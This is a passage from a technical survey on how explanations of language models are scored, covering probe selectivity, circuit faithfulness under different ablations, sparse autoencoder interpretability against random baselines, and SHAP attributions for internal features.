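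Training on one of the four corruption tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. About half would improve if the changes were random, so the tests overlap, but not enough for one to replace another. Training on added mistakes worsened the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases, probably because a model scores better on the mistake test by changing its answer and on the rewording test by keeping it.

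Training on the forgetting test transferred more reliably. It improved the corruption scores and CC-SHAP in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, where the researchers excluded one unstable configuration. They recommend the forgetting test as a training target but don't claim that any of the six metrics is valid. They left out hint tests because the results depend heavily on how a judge decides what counts as a mention.

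Some of the shared improvement may come from explanations that make a better case for the model's answer. Before training, one model was asked for a good way to improve health and chose "a spa trip", but wrote that spa trips might not improve general health. After training, it chose the same option and argued that spas provide rest, which is good for health. The new explanation supports the answer better and would probably score higher on several metrics, but it could still be a justification for an answer that the model had already chosen.

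## Scoring explanations of a model's internal parts

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithms inside a network by studying its activations rather than by removing words from the text it reads. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. A sparse autoencoder, one of the tools in the CHIVE tests, breaks each activation down into features. Researchers score all three with proxies too, because access to the model's internals doesn't give them a correct explanation to compare against.

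### What a probe's accuracy shows

If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy, the activations may represent parts of speech clearly, or the probe may have memorised which words are usually nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a control task to measure a probe's capacity for memorisation. The task gives each distinct word a random tag from the 45 in the dataset and keeps that tag every time the word occurs, so "great" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

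The results below are for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| Probe | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same type of probe scored 93.0% on the control task and 92.3% on the real one. Dropout, the usual way to regularize probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

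Selectivity also depends on the activations. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer had lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are harder to recognise there, so the probe has to rely more on other information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises selectivity for this dependence. Its probe, which prompts the language model itself, got 74.48% on random tags and about 94% on real ones, making it the least selective of the probes compared, contrary to the paper's other evidence. A random tag depends only on the word, and the activations contain information about the word, so success on the control task isn't due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which also takes into account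 how hard the labels are to learn. It reports that this method doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity.

Recent papers use controls designed for a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought will help when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. The controls therefore shuffle the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

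The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode a property, but the model may not use it. Hewitt and Liang also found high selectivity in a network with random weights that received ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6, although the network had never learned to use parts of speech.

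Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the activations and observing the output. One can erase the direction that the probe relies on, but *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the same information may be available along another direction. The paper's probes were at least 99.97% accurate on a task about odd and even counts, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 50%.

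### How much of the model's performance a circuit recovers

The most studied circuit in a language model concerns sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified a set of attention heads, and the connections between them, that supposedly does this. To test such a claim, experimenters ablate (overwrite) the activations outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's preference for "Mary" remains.

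Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examine the resulting score. With $M$ for the full model, $F$ for the ablated one, and each model's output measured in logits (the raw scores it computes before turning them into probabilities),

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(x)_{\text{Mary}} - F(x)_{\text{John}}}{M(x)_{\text{Mary}} - M(x)_{\text{John}}} \times 100\%.$$

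If the full model favours "Mary" by 4 logits and the circuit alone does so by 3, faithfulness is 75%. The experimenter also has to choose what to write over the other activations:

- Zero ablation uses zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the average activation over a set of similar prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the activation from one other prompt, such as the same sentence with different names.

Researchers must also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node, such as an attention head, changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Miller and colleagues list six such choices, and no two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made all six the same way.

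Wang and colleagues used mean ablation of nodes, leaving the circuit's nodes intact only at the word positions where it was supposed to operate, and found a faithfulness of 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median faithfulness rose well above 100%. They consider this the best test of the original claim, which was about specific edges and positions. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating nodes or edges outside the circuit at every position also lowered the scores.

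A score above 100% means that the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, so the parts left out must, overall, reduce the full model's preference for that answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studied sentences that invite a wrong first reading, reported a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%, for one circuit in the small model Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. Faithfulness moved towards 1 as the circuits included more features, but not steadily.

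Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 4 logits on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit favours it by 3 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 80%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Miller and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on real prompts, with some prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit that matches the model on average can therefore be a poor explanation of many individual predictions.

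### When the ablation changes the correct circuit

Miller and colleagues argue that there need not be a single correct ablation. They use Tracr models, tiny transformers compiled from a written program, so the algorithm is fully known. One of these models outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

In this model, one edge from the input carries only the position of each character, and the positions are the same for all inputs. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge, whereas resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another input, so the circuit can omit the edge. An earlier study tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used or approximated resampling, but scored them against the circuit that zero ablation requires. None fully recovered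 it. Miller and colleagues scored the algorithms against the circuit for resampling instead, and adapted the two that had ablated nodes to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

Resampling can also add misleading information. When the task was to identify which of three sports an athlete plays, mean-ablating the whole model left accuracy at about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Resampling the whole model left it at 0%, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. With resampling, a circuit's score on this task therefore depends partly on how well it counteracts activations that favor a wrong answer.

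Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the ablation to fit the question. Zero ablation is suitable when the circuit should include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, while mean ablation is suitable for studying how the model picks the right name, taking that earlier decision as given.

### Benchmarks with fixed rules

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, sets common tasks, models and scores. It measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cutoff, and reports two numbers. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better). The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better).

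The performance ratio and the distance score in *MIB* can rank methods differently. Suppose method A finds circuits with faithfulness 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0 at three sizes, and method B finds circuits with 0.9, 1.4 and 1.3. If we approximate the area behind each score with a simple average, B has the better performance ratio (1.20 against 0.83), but A has the better distance (0.17 against 0.27, where lower is better). *MIB* treats it as valid both to look for the parts that help with a task and to look for the parts that reproduce the model's behaviour, including its weaknesses. Fixed rules make results comparable, but *MIB* acknowledges that the metric and the replacement input still define the task.

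Comparing a circuit with a known one doesn't replace a faithfulness test. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites an earlier finding that circuits can overlap heavily and still differ in faithfulness, presumably because a few missing edges can matter a lot.

A circuit may also be sufficient without being necessary. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) looked for small groups of neurons that reproduce a prediction, then ablated each group to see whether the prediction disappeared. With 20 neurons, 14 of 16 circuits recovered at least 95% of the model's performance, but ablating the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11 of the 16 cases. In some of the other cases, different pathways evidently supported the same word.

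### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a weighted sum of learned directions,

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j,$$

where each $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of one feature and nearly all the strengths $z_j$ are zero. There are far too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it most. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other texts. The accuracy of those predictions is the feature's auto-interpretability score.

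Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score depends on anything the network learned in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, and scored 100 features per autoencoder. For the largest model, the trained and random versions had similar scores. For the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, so how well the score separates trained from random models depends on size. A control in which each word's input was fresh random noise scored near chance.

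A random network still processes the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "great", and the description "the word *great*" will predict its activity well. The score is accurate for that feature, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues distinguished the trained network from the random ones by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in the trained network's later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random networks still responded to only one or a few.

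They conclude that a high average score is not enough evidence of learned computation, and recommend routinely comparing trained networks with randomised ones. They explicitly leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model trained and instead restricted the autoencoder by tying parts of it to random starting values. These baselines nearly matched ordinary autoencoders on auto-interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which swaps feature values between two prompts to make the model output, for example, that Paris is in Japan, without changing its other answers about Paris.

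The baseline that did best on editing was only partly random, because its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a target at right angles to its starting direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning. With completely fixed random directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The score for predicting concepts hardly fell, and at one setting it was 0.70 with either learned or fixed directions. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

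Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features that were active at very different rates. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the ones active most often. The fourth type recovered 43%. The researchers describe their results as a critique of the evaluation methods, not a judgment on sparse autoencoders.

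### SHAP scores for internal features

Researchers can also apply attribution methods to features instead of words. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained probes to predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences from the features, and used SHAP and two gradient-based methods to score each feature's contribution to the probe. They then changed features inside GPT-2 and measured its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

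On a probe with a hidden layer, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at 0.28 at most. This may be partly because the scores explain the probe, while the effects are measured on GPT-2, which may not use the same features.

Most of the early tests used only 20 features, so a correlation had to reach about 0.45 in either direction to be statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of tests. SHAP's correlation with the size of the effects was −0.298 for 20 random features and +0.210 for all 116 features that passed a filter. When the tests were repeated with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 80 tests on the linear probe and none of the 70 on the other probe remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With all 116 features, and changes made only at the last word, four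 of eight tests on the linear probe and two of seven on the other probe remained significant. Three of those four are the same result, because the three methods are mathematically identical on a linear probe.

SHAP did even worse at predicting whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful", with a correlation of −0.054 on the linear probe. The probe's plain weights reached 0.410. Averaging probably explains much of the difference. The average SHAP score of feature $j$ on a linear probe is

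$$\Phi_j = w_j(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ the feature's mean activation in 2,000 test sentences and $\mu_j$ its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from SST-2, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling error and its sign is nearly arbitrary. SHAP scores for single sentences don't have this problem, and they predicted direction better than the averages did.

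The direction of the measured effect is also uncertain. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose the strength of their changes by the effect on a separate probe in layer 11, but judged the results by GPT-2's preference between the two words. They investigated a sign inversion and report that this mismatch matters in small samples. They don't give results for the same features under both measures, so it is unclear how often switching measures would reverse the sign.

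### Failures shared with highlighted words

Several of these problems also affect token attributions. A circuit's score depends on the value that replaces an activation, much as comprehensiveness depends on how a removed word is replaced. Backup pathways hide a circuit's importance when the circuit is removed, just as "superb" hides the importance of "great" when only "great" is removed. Averages hide failures on individual inputs, and attribution methods agree with one another more than with the effects they are meant to predict.

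Choosing units is a larger problem inside the model than in its input text. Text comes in words, but researchers have to decide whether to divide a network into heads, neurons, edges or features, and the results depend on the division. Probes and autoencoders also add a second trained model, which can score well by itself. ROAR has a related weakness because it scores a retrained model. In earlier tests, word highlights from a BERT classifier changed as soon as its weights were randomised. The features of a randomised network presumably change as well, but their average interpretability score can stay almost the same, so the score does not reflect a difference that a direct comparison would reveal.

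### What internal interventions can test

The best reason to examine a model's internal parts is that removing input can't test some claims. For example, two sentiment models might both answer "positive" whenever a review contains "great" or "superb", but the first has one component that detects either word, while the second has a separate component for each. Any score based on how their outputs change when words are removed will be the same for both models. Disabling one of these components can distinguish the models, because the first will stop recognising both words while the second will still recognise one.

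Interventions can also leave the text intact, as in the example with John and Mary, where the model reads a complete sentence and the replacement activations come from other complete sentences. The resulting mixture of activations may still be one that no real text would produce. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation against this objection. It argues that unusual activations outside a circuit matter only if the circuit depends on them, and that they should then harm performance much more often than help it. Unusual activations would therefore usually make a circuit look worse than it is. However, scores above 100% show that ablation can also strengthen a circuit's output, which is a reason for caution.

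Causal scrubbing is stricter than mean ablation because it also checks whether a component computes what researchers claim it does. If they claim that a component detects even numbers, they replace its activation on one even number with its activation on another, and the output should stay the same. A circuit whose parts are described incorrectly can pass mean ablation but is likely to fail causal scrubbing. The paper on weight-sparse transformers reports early experiments in which just one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. It validates its circuits with mean ablation and describes full causal scrubbing as a goal for future work.
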